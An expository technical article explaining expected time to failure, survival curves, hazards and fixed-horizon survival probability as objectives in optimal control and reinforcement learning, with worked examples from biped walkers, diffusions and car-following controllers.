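# Expected time to failure and survival probability as objectives in optimal control and reinforcement learning

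## Failure times, survival curves and hazards

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a robot or a spacecraft, to do as well as possible by a stated measure. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent pursues the same goal by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour according to the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Both fields usually use a sum of costs or rewards as the measure. For some systems, though, it matters most that they keep working, so it is natural to measure how long they last. Expected time to failure is the average number of steps before the system fails. Survival probability is the chance that it gets through a given number of steps without failing.

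Saglam and Byl (2018) argue in *First Passage Value* that two-legged robots are bound to fall once the terrain is rough enough, so the average number of steps before a fall is a sensible measure of their stability. They suggest measuring cars the same way, by the average number of intersections or miles between accidents. Such systems are neither stable nor unstable in the ordinary sense, because they work well for a long time before a disturbance makes them fail.

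### Decision processes with a failure state

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which time advances in steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* lists its components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that gives the expected immediate reward. For a walking robot, the state might be its posture and speed, and the action a set of motor commands. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If the robot's history does matter, for example because a motor overheats, the modeller has to add the relevant information, such as the motor's temperature, to the state.

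A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. Once the agent commits to a policy, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, a random process with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The policy determines these probabilities. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* illustrates such a chain with R. A. Howard's image of a frog jumping between lily pads, where the probability of each jump depends only on the frog's current pad.

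Some states count as failure, such as those in which a robot has fallen or a car has crashed. Together they form the failure set, and all other states are safe. The model treats failure as absorbing, so the process can enter the failure set but never leave it. A real robot can get up again, but the question is when it first falls, and Saglam and Byl explain that making failure absorbing does not change the system's behaviour up to that point.

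The modeller can combine several ways to fail into a single state, so that slipping and hitting a wall count as the same event. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this can be done for terminal states in general. The process usually stays in the absorbing state and earns no further reward, a convention that *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) applies to goal states.

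### Why not simply forbid failure?

Control engineers often define safety more strictly, as never leaving the safe set. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, has no largest possible value, so at every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out of a bounded safe set in that single step. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that over an endless run such a disturbance occurs with probability 1.

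This conclusion can fail if the safe set is unbounded. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, state the same conclusion for unbounded noise without restricting the safe set, which seems too broad. For example, suppose a walker drifts steadily away from a cliff edge while Gaussian gusts push him back and forth. If the safe ground extends without limit, his probability of never going over the edge is positive, though less than one.

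When noise has a maximum size, survival may be guaranteed. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) studied systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and independent disturbances drawn from a closed and bounded range. They proved that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a region, failure is certain from every starting state, even if disturbances are usually mild.

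"Never enter the failure set" is a hard constraint, which a policy either satisfies or violates. If noise makes every policy violate it, the constraint cannot help the designer choose between policies. An objective gives every policy a score, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest. Even if every policy eventually fails, one that typically fails after a million steps scores higher than one that fails after ten.

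A middle course is to use a constraint that tolerates some failures. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, minimizes an ordinary running cost while keeping the probability of failure below a threshold that the user picks.

### The failure time and its curve

The failure time τ, also called the exit time or first-passage time, is the first step at which the system enters the failure set. It is random because the same policy, started from the same state, lasts longer on some runs than on others. Some authors define it slightly differently. Patil, for example, sets it to the end of the mission if the system is still safe then. Here τ has no such cap and is infinite on a run that never fails.

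The survival curve S(t) is the probability that τ is later than t, given the policy and the starting state:

S(t) = P(τ > t)

A system that starts safe has S(0) = 1, and the curve can then only stay level or fall. Much of the control literature uses the complement, 1 − S(K), which Cosner and colleagues call the "K-step exit probability" of the safe set.

The hazard is the probability of failing at the next step, given survival so far:

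h(t) = P(τ = t + 1 | τ > t) = 1 − S(t + 1)/S(t)

The hazard is the probability of failing in a step, given survival so far. Suppose 1,000 identical robots start walking, and 100 fall in the first step, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. Fewer robots fall each time, but the hazard stays at 10% because only 900 robots are still upright before the second step and 810 before the third.

Rearranging the definition gives S(t + 1) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)). Applying this step by step from S(0) = 1 turns the survival curve into a product:

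S(t) = (1 − h(0)) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1))

The hazards determine the survival curve, and the curve determines the hazards as long as the survival probability is above zero. Mestres and colleagues use the product to turn a limit on the risk at each step into a guarantee for a whole run. If the controller keeps the chance of failing at the next step to at most δ in every safe state, the chance of surviving H steps is at least (1 − δ)^H. Guaranteeing 99% survival over 1,000 steps then requires a δ of at most about one in 100,000. The bound uses the largest permitted hazard at every step, so a system that spends most of its time in much safer states will have a higher chance of survival than the bound gives.

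### From the curve to the mean

The expected time to failure is the mean of τ, written E[τ], and it equals the sum of the survival curve:

E[τ] = S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …

The mean failure time is the sum of S(t) over all t = 0, 1, 2, …. To see why, suppose each run is recorded as a sequence of indicators, with a 1 at t if the system has not failed by step t and a 0 if it has. A run with τ = 3 gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, which adds up to 3, and in every run the indicators add up to τ. The mean of τ is therefore the sum of the indicators' means (this holds for an infinite sum because no term is negative). The mean of the indicator at t is the probability that τ > t, which is S(t). On a bar chart of the survival curve with bars of width 1, the mean failure time is the total area of the bars.

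The sum is infinite whenever the system has a positive chance of never failing, because the curve then levels off above zero. It can also be infinite when failure is certain. If the hazard is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, then S(t) = 1/(t + 1), which falls to zero so slowly that the sum is still infinite.

The simplest case, and the most useful one, is a hazard that stays the same at every step. If h(t) = h for all t, with h above zero, every factor in the product is 1 − h, and

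S(t) = (1 − h)^t

The sum of the curve is then a geometric series:

E[τ] = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)^2 + … = 1/h

A shorter argument gives the same mean, m. The system always takes one step. With probability 1 − h it is still safe afterwards, and because the hazard has not changed, the expected number of further steps is again m. So m = 1 + (1 − h)m, which gives m = 1/h.

The robots with a 10% hazard therefore last 10 steps on average, but a minority of long runs pulls this mean up. Only about 35% of the robots get past step 10, since 0.9^10 is roughly 0.35.

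### Several safe states

In most systems the risk of failure depends on the state. A robot in mid-stumble is more likely to fall than one standing steadily. If the policy is fixed and the number of states is finite, a matrix can describe this dependence. Let the safe states be numbered from 1 to n, and let Q be the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from safe state i to safe state j in one step. Q leaves out the failure state, so row i sums to 1 minus the probability of failing on the next step from state i.

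Multiplying Q by itself chains the steps together. The entry of Q^t in row i and column j is the probability that a system starting in state i is in safe state j after t steps. Because failure is absorbing, a system that is safe at step t has been safe all along. Adding up row i therefore gives the probability of having survived t steps from state i. In matrix notation, with **1** for a column of ones,

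S(t) = Q^t **1**

where S(t) is now a column with one survival probability for each starting state. Summing over t gives the column m of expected times to failure:

m = (I + Q + Q^2 + …) **1** = (I − Q)^(−1) **1**

Here I is the identity matrix. The second step is the geometric series again, with Q in place of 1 − h. *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain* notes that this step is valid when the powers of Q shrink to zero. They do so whenever the system can eventually reach failure from every safe state. A finite chain of that kind always has a finite mean time to failure, so it cannot produce the slowly falling survival curve 1/(t + 1). The shorter argument also carries over and gives m = **1** + Qm, where **1** counts the next step and Qm is the expected number of steps after it.

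Saglam and Byl illustrate the method with a biased coin that lands heads 1% of the time. The game ends when two heads come up in a row, which here plays the part of failure. There are two safe states: "tails last" (which includes the start of the game) and "one head". From "tails last" the next flip leads back to the same state with probability 0.99 and to "one head" with probability 0.01, so the first row of Q is (0.99, 0.01). From "one head" a tail leads back to "tails last" and a head ends the game, so the second row is (0.99, 0). The two equations are

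m(tails last) = 1 + 0.99 m(tails last) + 0.01 m(one head)

m(one head) = 1 + 0.99 m(tails last)

and their solution is 10,100 flips from "tails last" and 10,000 from "one head". A player who is one flip from losing can expect a game only 1% shorter, because 99 times out of 100 the danger passes at once.

The hazard of this game changes over time even though the coin stays the same. Starting from "tails last", the hazard is zero at the first flip, 0.01% at the second and about 0.0099% at the third, and it barely changes after that. The hazard at any flip is an average over the states a surviving game might be in, and the probabilities of those states take a few flips to settle.

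### An example with three options

A small decision problem can be used to compare objectives. An agent starts in a place where the hazard is 1% per step. It can STAY there or cross to one of two refuges, B or C. The hazard is lower in the refuges, but crossing is dangerous and takes one step. The agent can cross only once, so it cannot leave a refuge after reaching it.

| Policy | Chance of dying in the first step | Hazard in each later step | Survival curve S(t) |
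|---|---|---|---|
| STAY | 1% | 1% | 0.99^t |
| Cross to B | 30% | 0.5% | 0.7 × 0.995^(t−1) for t ≥ 1 |
| Cross to C | 60% | 0.4% | 0.4 × 0.996^(t−1) for t ≥ 1 |

All three curves start from S(0) = 1. STAY has a constant hazard h, so its curve is (1 − h)^t. The curves for B and C assume that the agent crosses in the first step. For B, the agent survives the crossing with probability 0.7 and each of the next t − 1 steps with probability 0.995. The curve for C is calculated the same way.

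The matrix Q gives the same result. Under the policy of crossing to B, the only safe states that matter are the starting place and B. The row for the starting place has one nonzero entry, 0.7, for moving to B, and the row for B has one, 0.995, for staying there. For an agent at the starting place, Q^t **1** is therefore 0.7 × 0.995^(t−1).

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the survival curve for STAY is a straight line that slopes gently down from 1. The other two curves drop sharply in the first step and then follow straight lines that are shallower than STAY's. The crossing determines the size of the drop, and the refuge determines the slope afterwards. Choosing among the three policies means comparing whole curves, each of which can be summarized in several ways.

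## Expected time to failure

In the three-option example, an agent that stays where it is has a constant hazard of 1% per step, so its expected time to failure is 1/0.01 = 100 steps. Crossing to B takes one step and has a 0.7 probability of reaching a refuge where the mean is 200 steps, which gives 1 + 0.7 × 200 = 141 steps. Crossing to C has a 0.4 probability of reaching a refuge where the mean is 250 steps, which gives 1 + 0.4 × 250 = 101 steps. Crossing to B therefore maximizes expected time to failure, even though 30% of agents die on the way.

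Comparing policies one by one is easy here because the agent has only one real decision. A walking robot chooses an action at every step, so it has far too many possible policies to list.

### The dynamic programming equation

Dynamic programming finds the best policy without listing them all. Let V(x) be the largest expected time to failure that any policy can achieve from state x. The next step always counts as one. It leads to some state y, and because the process is Markov, the best that the agent can do from there is V(y), however it arrived. So

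V(x) = 1 + max over actions a of Σ P(y | x, a) V(y)

where the sum runs over the possible next states y, P(y | x, a) is the probability of reaching y, and V = 0 in the failure set. This is the equation m = **1** + Qm for a fixed policy, with a choice of action added. The best policy takes a maximizing action in every state.

In the example, V is 200 in refuge B and 250 in refuge C, so at the starting place

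V = 1 + max(0.99 V, 0.7 × 200, 0.4 × 250)

The solution is V = 141. Crossing to B contributes 140 to the maximum and staying contributes 0.99 × 141 = 139.59, so crossing at once is slightly better than waiting a step first.

For larger problems, a standard method is value iteration, which starts from V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After n rounds, the result is the largest expected number of steps before failure, counting only the first n steps. The method therefore needs at least as many rounds as the number of steps the system typically lasts, which makes it very slow if a good policy lasts a billion steps.

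Reliability engineers call the same quantity the mean time to failure. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Supervisory control to maximize mean time to failure in discrete event systems*, search for a good policy by starting with the states that a machine needs to do its job. They then add other states one at a time, starting with the least failure-prone, and keep each one only if it raises the mean. In their model of a power transformer, the mean time to failure is 11.1 years without overhauls, 15.1 years with major overhauls and 49.8 years with both major and minor ones.

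### Continuous time

Many control problems use continuous time and a continuous state. The usual model of noise is Brownian motion B, a continuous random path whose change over a period of length Δ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance Δ. A controlled diffusion adds a push, or drift, u:

dX = u dt + σ dB

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Over a short period Δ, the time until exit from the safe set satisfies the same relation as before, with Δ in place of one step: V(x) equals Δ plus the expected value of V at the new position. Expanding V around x, that expected value is approximately V(x) + u V′(x) Δ + ½σ² V″(x) Δ. The two V(x) terms cancel, and dividing by Δ gives

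0 = 1 + max over u of [u V′(x)] + ½σ² V″(x)

with V = 0 at the edge of the safe set. The 1 is the passage of time, the middle term is the benefit of steering, and the last is the effect of noise. Zhang and Hu, in *An ODE Comparison Theorem with Application in the Optimal Exit Time Control*, give the version for a fixed control law, which has no maximum, in any number of dimensions.

The equation has a simple solution when the safe set is the interval (−d, d), the noise has σ = 1 and the push can have any size up to 1. The mean exit time is longest from the centre and falls towards the edges, so u V′ is largest when the controller pushes towards the centre at full strength. On the right half of the interval this means u = −1, and the equation becomes

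½V″ − V′ + 1 = 0

By symmetry V′(0) = 0, which gives V′(x) = 1 − e^(2x). Integrating from x to the edge, where V = 0, gives

V(x) = (e^(2d) − e^(2x))/2 − (d − x)

With control, the mean exit time from the centre is (e^(2d) − 1)/2 − d. Without control, the equation is ½V″ = −1 and its solution is d² − x², so the mean exit time from the centre is d².

| Half-width d | Mean exit time from the centre, no control | Mean exit time from the centre, best control |
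|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 198 |

Control makes little difference in a narrow interval, because noise can carry the system out before the push has much effect. In a wide interval, the noise has to overcome the push over the whole distance to the edge, so the mean time to failure grows exponentially with d instead of as d².

With control, the mean also depends much less on where the system starts. For d = 3, it is 198 from the centre and 190 from x = 1.5, halfway to the edge. From x = 2.9 it is about 36. Most runs from there end almost at once, but about 18% get back to the centre and then last another 198 units of time on average.

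### Charging for effort

The controller in this example pushes at full strength even when it is a hair's breadth from the centre, because pushing costs nothing. If effort uses fuel or wears out a motor, the designer can set its cost against a reward for survival. Lefebvre (2011), in *Maximizing the Mean Exit Time of a Brownian Motion from an Interval*, studied a payoff of this kind:

expected payoff = E[∫ (λ − ½q u²) dt], from the start until exit

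Here λ is the reward per unit of time survived and q sets the price of effort. Suppose first that the control produces a drift of b u, for some constant b, and that the noise has σ = 1. If W(x) is the best expected payoff from x, the dynamic programming equation is

0 = λ + max over u of [b u W′ − ½q u²] + ½W″

The best effort is u = b W′/q, and substituting it gives

0 = λ + (b²/2q)(W′)² + ½W″

The squared derivative makes this equation nonlinear and so, in general, hard to solve. Lefebvre and Zitouni (2012), in *General LQG Homing Problems in One Dimension*, describe a change of variable, due to Peter Whittle, that removes it. Set α = b²/q and W = (1/α) ln M. Differentiating the logarithm twice produces a second squared term, which cancels the first and leaves

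½M″ + αλM = 0, with M = 1 at both edges

This linear equation has the solution M(x) = cos(ωx)/cos(ωd), where ω = √(2αλ), and the best effort is u = −(ω/b) tan(ωx). The controller does nothing at the centre and pushes back harder as x approaches either edge.

With b = q = d = 1 and a survival reward of 0.5 per unit of time, the best payoff from the centre is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a controller that never pushes. With a reward of 1, these payoffs are 1.86 and 1; with a reward of 1.2, they are about 3.8 and 1.2. At a reward of π²/8, or about 1.234, cos(ωd) reaches zero and the best payoff becomes infinite.

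This is because a controller can keep the system inside forever by pushing hard enough near the edges. The smallest average control penalty for doing so is π²/8 per unit of time. If the reward per unit of time exceeds this, the total net reward grows without limit the longer the system stays inside.

A random walk shows the same effect without calculus. In *Discrete homing problems* (Lefebvre and Kounta, 2013), a walker on the integers fails when it reaches k or −k. Each step moves it by +1 or −1 at random, and the controller can add a push of +1 or −1, which subtracts 1 from the reward. The paper proves that the total reward is infinite if the reward per step is more than 1, since the controller can then push at every step and still gain. It also asserts that for rewards per step up to 1, the total is finite and the best policy is never to push.

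That second claim is wrong when k is 3 or more. For example, when k = 3, a controller can push inwards only from 2 and −2. The walker then stays at 2 or moves to 0 when it is at 2, so it never fails. It spends a third of its time at 2 or −2, so the average cost is 1/3 per step, and a reward of 0.5 per step already gives an unlimited payoff. For general k of at least 2, pushing only from the last safe positions has an average cost of 1/(2k − 3) per step, and any reward per step above that gives an unlimited payoff.

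Whittle's change of variable does not always work. Lefebvre and Zitouni state the condition: the ratio of b²/q to the variance of the noise must be the same at every position. It fails in the main case that Lefebvre solved, where the drift is b x u, so that the control has no effect at the centre and grows stronger towards the edges. He solved the nonlinear equation directly, using Bessel functions, and found a critical reward of about

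(1.455/d)⁴ × q/(2b²)

With b = q = d = 1, the critical reward is about 2.24. It is higher than 1.234 because the control is weaker everywhere inside the interval, so confinement takes more effort. Above the critical reward, the formula for the best control still gives values, but some of them would push the process outwards, which is how Lefebvre noticed that the formula no longer applied.

### A fixed budget of control

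Zhang and Hu instead limit effort by adding up the square of the push over all positions in the safe set and keeping the total within a fixed bound. A push at a given position counts the same toward the total whether the system visits that position constantly or almost never.

Ordinary dynamic programming no longer applies to this problem, because it relies on the best action in one state not restricting the actions available in another. With a shared budget, a stronger push at one position leaves less for the rest, so the designer has to choose the whole control law at once.

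Zhang and Hu proved that with constant noise and a symmetric objective on an interval, some optimal control law is symmetric, provided that an optimal law exists. The law therefore only has to be found on half the interval. Their worked example seeks the law that achieves a required mean exit time from the centre with the least control effort. This law uses almost no effort near the centre and most of its effort about midway between the centre and the edge.

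This pattern arises because pushing slightly harder at x raises the mean exit time in proportion to the product of the time the system spends near x and the slope V′(x), which measures how much a small displacement matters. The slope is zero at the centre, and the time is zero at the edge because the system leaves as soon as it gets there, so the product is largest somewhere in between. Lefebvre's payoff instead penalizes a push only while it is applied, so a strong push near a rarely visited edge adds little to the total penalty.

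### Planning while the system runs

Solving for V over the whole state space becomes impractical when the state has many components. Model predictive control avoids this by planning only from the current state. At each step it computes a plan over a limited future, carries out the first action, observes the resulting state and plans again. *Model predictive control for drift counteraction of stochastic constrained linear systems* (Zidek, Kolmanovsky and Bemporad, 2021) applies this method to the mean time before a system violates its constraints.

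The controller designed by Zidek and colleagues builds a tree of the most likely sequences of disturbances. Each branch has a probability, and each node has a variable that is 0 if the constraints have held so far and 1 if they have not. An optimization program then picks control inputs that minimize the probability-weighted sum of these variables, which is the same as maximizing the mean time to violation within the tree. They proved that, if an optimal policy exists, the controller's mean time to violation comes as close as desired to the true maximum when the tree is large enough.

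The method was tested on a simulated car that follows another. The follower must keep a time gap of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and stay below 30 metres per second, while the speed of the car ahead varies randomly between 27 and 32. If the car ahead stays above 30 for long enough, the follower must either break the speed limit or let the gap grow too wide. Another car may also cut in when the gap is wide, a possibility the planner does not account for.

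With a tree of 100 nodes and no penalty on control, the predictive controller achieved a mean time to violation of 858 seconds, but the car kept changing speed sharply. A small penalty on acceleration and braking made the ride smoother and reduced the mean to 465 seconds. Dynamic programming with the same penalty required about six hours of advance computation and achieved a mean of 539 seconds. The predictive controller came closer to that mean as its tree grew.

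Larger effort penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 reduced the mean time to failure to 303 and 13.4 seconds. The policy found at 0.1 cannot be optimal. Acceleration never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the policy that lasts 303 seconds on average would lose at most about 30 to the penalty and still score over 270. A likely cause is that the program weights survival by the probability of each branch but counts the effort on every branch at full weight, which overstates the expected penalty.

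### A walker on rough ground

In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) used the mean number of steps before a fall to design a controller for a simulated compass gait walker. This robot has two one-metre legs joined at the hip, with no knees or ankle motors. A motor turns the hip, and a push-off of fixed strength adds energy at every step.

Once per step, the policy picks a target angle between the legs from 11 values between 15 and 40 degrees. A simple feedback controller then drives the hip towards that angle. The difference in height between consecutive footholds is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Byl and Tedrake acknowledge that this is somewhat artificial, because on real ground the height depends on where the foot lands.

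Byl and Tedrake modelled the walker as a Markov decision process, recording its state just after each foot lands. The state consists of the horizontal and vertical distances between the feet and two angular speeds. They covered these states with a grid of 19 × 10 × 10 × 10 points and simulated single steps from those points. A step seldom ends exactly on a grid point, so they divided its outcome among five neighbouring points, with weights that serve as transition probabilities. Any state outside the grid counts as a fall.

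They then ran value iteration, with one point for each step that leaves the walker upright:

V_n(x) = max over a of Σ P(y | x, a) [g(y) + 0.9 V_(n−1)(y)]

where g(y) is 1 if the walker is upright in y and 0 if it has fallen. (They wrote it as a cost to minimize, which is equivalent.) The factor of 0.9 is a discount, which they included so that the values would settle at finite numbers. It makes later steps count for less, so the objective is no longer exactly the mean number of steps, although the paper describes it that way. The means that they report are what the resulting policies achieve, and policies with higher means may exist.

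One version of the policy uses only the statistics of the terrain. Another also uses the height of the next foothold, which adds a fifth variable to the state and makes the grid 19 times larger.

| Standard deviation of height change per step | Mean steps, no lookahead | Mean steps, next height known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | about 76 | 12,000 |
| 0.5 cm | about 10,000 | more than a billion |

Knowing one height helps so much because the walker can adjust its stride. A short step loses less energy, leaving more for a climb, and a longer step suits a descent. For comparison, an unpowered walker of the same build lasts about 9 steps going down a 4-degree slope with 0.5 cm of variation.

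The largest mean times to failure are calculated from the transition matrix, because simulating a billion steps many times over is infeasible. Byl and Tedrake estimate the mean from one of the matrix's eigenvalues, which is closely related to the long-run failure rate. The estimate's accuracy depends on the grid. They argue that the grid adds noise, so the true means are, if anything, higher than the estimates.

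In *Quantifying and Optimizing Robustness of Bipedal Walking Gaits on Rough Terrain*, Saglam and Byl tuned the gait of a simulated five-part robot either for low energy use on flat ground or for the mean number of steps before falling on rough ground. They did this with two kinds of controller and tested the resulting gaits on slopes with a standard deviation of 1 degree. With the first kind, the energy-saving gait lasted 7.3 steps on average and the gait tuned for the mean lasted 113. With the second, the averages were 2.2 and 1.6 × 10^14 steps.

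The last number is slightly above the roughly 10^14 that their software could compute reliably. On rougher ground, where falls happen soon enough to simulate, the method was fairly accurate. It predicted 5.5 and 10.6 steps for the two tuned gaits, and 10,000 simulated runs gave 6.1 and 10.5.

### When the mean is infinite

Byl and Tedrake also tried terrain that repeats every seven metres, with no random variation. A walker that got through the first seven metres often settled into a fixed pattern of about twenty steps and could then continue forever. They could no longer distinguish between policies, because the mean times to failure were all enormous.

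The problem is worst when a policy has any chance of never failing. Suppose policy A fails in the first step with probability 99% and otherwise never fails, while policy B never fails. Both have infinite expected time to failure, so this objective ranks them equally, although B is plainly better. It also ranks A above a policy that always fails after exactly a billion years.

The dynamic programming equation also no longer guarantees that choosing a best action at every step is optimal. If refuge B is perfectly safe in the example with three options, the starting place has infinite value, because crossing succeeds with probability 0.7. Staying for another step is worth 1 + 0.99 × ∞, which is also infinite, so staying counts as a best action. But an agent that stays at every step never crosses and lasts only 100 steps on average.

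In some systems, the mean time to failure is finite under every policy. Suppose the chance of failing within the next n steps is at least p > 0 from every safe state and under every policy. Then the mean is at most n/p under every policy. Zidek and colleagues prove a similar bound for systems in which some disturbance, if repeated often enough, overpowers every permitted control. For diffusions, *Transition Path Sampling Using Koopman Operators and Exit-Time Optimal Control* (2026) proves that every admissible control has a finite mean exit time, under assumptions that include bounded drift.

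Even then, the best mean can be infinite if the allowed controls have no common limit on their strength. In the drift example, if the maximum push is c instead of 1, the mean exit time starting at the centre is (e^(2cd) − 1)/(2c²) − d/c. This is finite for every c but grows without bound as c increases.

Saglam and Byl avoid infinite means by making the simulated terrain rough enough that every gait eventually fails. This makes the means finite but may not correct the bad ranking. If the 1% of policy A's runs that survive the first step instead face a hazard of one in a trillion at each later step, the policy's mean is about 10 billion steps. A policy with a constant hazard of one in a billion has a mean of only 1 billion, so maximizing the mean still selects policy A, which fails at the first step in 99% of runs.

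When mean times to failure are infinite, one remedy is to compare policies first by their probability of never failing, which ranks B (100%) above A (1%). If two policies have the same probability s of never failing, the designer can compare their sums of S(t) − s, which are often finite and are larger for the policy whose failures come later. This does not help with the modified policy A, because both policies in that comparison are certain to fail eventually.

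Counting only the first T steps handles both cases. The objective becomes the mean of min(τ, T), which equals S(0) + S(1) + … + S(T − 1) and is at most T. With T = 1,000, the original policy A scores about 11 and policy B scores 1,000. The modified policy A also scores about 11, while the policy compared with it scores almost 1,000. Value iteration computes the best score exactly in T rounds, though the best action may now depend on how many steps remain.

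The designer's choice of T can change how the policies rank. In the modified example, policy A ranks above the other policy once T exceeds roughly 100 billion steps. Discounting later steps, as in Byl and Tedrake's value iteration, also keeps the total finite, but the designer must similarly choose a discount factor. *On the asymptotic of exit problems for controlled Markov diffusion processes* (2018) describes maximizing the mean exit time as a standard formulation but minimizes the rate of exit instead.

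## Probability of surviving a fixed horizon

Many tasks have a fixed end, such as a lander's descent of a few minutes or a delivery drone's single flight. Expected time to failure is a poor objective for these tasks because it rewards survival after the task is over. The survival probability S(T) measures only whether the agent survives to a stated horizon T. It counts a crash in the first second the same as a crash in the last, so an agent close to failure can take a gamble with no added penalty if it fails sooner.

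### Working backwards from the deadline

Let V_n(x) be the largest probability of surviving n more steps that any policy can achieve from state x. With no steps left, V_0(x) is 1 in every safe state. With n steps left,

V_n(x) = max over actions a of Σ P(y | x, a) V_(n−1)(y)

where the sum runs over the safe next states y only. The computation starts at the deadline and works back to the present. After T rounds it gives the largest possible S(T) for every starting state. Unlike the equation for the mean, it has no "1 +", because getting through a step earns nothing in itself.

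*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) derived this recursion for systems whose state combines a discrete mode, such as which heater is on, with continuous quantities, such as temperatures. Amin, Abate and colleagues had already treated safety checking as an optimal control problem in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Their running example is a controller that must keep several rooms within a temperature range but can run only one heater at a time. Noise disturbs the temperatures, and the model can include switching commands that take effect late or not at all.

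Abate and colleagues proved that the recursion gives the highest achievable survival probability, and that a policy achieves it by taking a maximizing action at every step. When there are infinitely many actions, a maximizing action may not exist because each action can be improved on by another, so they give a condition that guarantees one exists. The result also identifies the starting states from which some policy survives with at least a required probability, such as 99%.

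### One reward at the end

Each step of a run has an indicator that is 1 if the step is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The product of these indicators is 1 if the run survives and 0 otherwise, so the survival probability S(T) is the expected value of a product, whereas ordinary control problems maximize the expected value of a sum.

Making failure states absorbing removes the difference, because the last indicator then equals the whole product. A single reward of 1 for being in a safe state at step T therefore has expected value S(T), and any method for finite-horizon problems can maximize it. Schmid and Lygeros (2022) use the same equivalence in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, where they count a run as safe if it is in a target set at a chosen time.

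If the model lets the system leave the safe set and return, the modeller can add to the state a bit that switches from 1 to 0 at the first violation and stays there. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses this method and replaces the product with the bit's final value.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that a controller that observes the full state can maximize S(T) with a deterministic rule based only on the present state and the time. A controller that sees the state only through noisy sensors would usually track the probability of each present state, given its observations. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) points out that this is not sufficient for maximizing S(T). Two histories can lead to the same beliefs about where the system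 is now but different beliefs about whether it has already failed. The controller can solve this problem by tracking the joint probability of the present state and a bit that records whether the system has already failed.

### Why the time left matters

At the starting place in the three-option example, the recursion is

V_n = max(0.99 V_(n−1), 0.7 × 0.995^(n−1), 0.4 × 0.996^(n−1))

and the best option depends on n. STAY is best with up to 69 steps left, crossing to B is best with 70 to 558, and crossing to C is best from 559 on.

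| Horizon T | STAY | Cross to B | Cross to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 66.9% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 42.6% | 26.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.47% | 0.73% |

A dangerous crossing adds risk now and reduces it later, so it improves the probability of surviving to the horizon only if enough steps remain. A controller that maximizes expected time to failure chooses B however long the task lasts.

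The best action can also change during a run. Suppose a locked door blocks the way to the refuges for the first 40 steps of a 100-step task. Crossing to B would have been best at the start, but when the door opens with 60 steps left, the agent has a 55% chance of surviving if it stays and 52% if it crosses. A policy that maximizes S(T) therefore needs a separate rule for each number of remaining steps, whereas one rule for all times is enough to maximize a finite mean.

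The best action depends on the time left only because there is a deadline. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, studied a task with no time limit in which the system has to reach a target before it fails, such as an aircraft trying to land without a collision. They assume that every policy eventually brings the system to either the target or failure, along with some continuity conditions, and prove that some policy that does not change over time is optimal. The best action also does not depend on time if the deadline is random and, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving at each step.

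### How long a horizon?

S(T) separates policies well only if T is comparable to how long they last. Two policies with constant hazards of 1% and 0.9% per step have survival probabilities of 99% and 99.1% over one step, 36.6% and 40.5% over 100 steps, and less than one in ten million each over 2,000 steps. For a small difference in a constant hazard h, the gap in S(T) is proportional to T(1 − h)^(T−1), which is largest when T is close to the mean time to failure, 1/h.

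This loss of resolution is a practical problem when a learning agent's only feedback is whether each run survived. Nearly every run survives if T is too short and fails if T is too long, and in both cases the agent needs a very large number of runs to tell which policy is better.

The logarithm of S(T) makes small probabilities easier to distinguish. Over 2,000 steps, ln S(T) is −20.1 for the first policy and −18.1 for the second. The logarithm also turns products into sums, which suggests a way to reward the agent at every step instead of once at the end.

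### The log of survival as a reward

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, assumes that the agent knows s(x), the probability of surviving the next step from state x, and proposes ln s(x) as the reward for each step. This reward is zero if the agent is certain to survive the step and negative otherwise.

To see where this comes from, let x_0, x_1, … be the states that the agent would visit if it never died. Given this path, the chance of surviving T steps is the product of the one-step probabilities. The path is random, so S(T) is the expected value of that product. The logarithm is a concave function, which means that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). So

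ln S(T) ≥ E[ln s(x_0) + ln s(x_1) + … + ln s(x_(T−1))]

The right-hand side is an expected sum of rewards, which standard reinforcement learning can maximize. Increasing it raises the lower bound on S(T) but may not raise S(T) itself.

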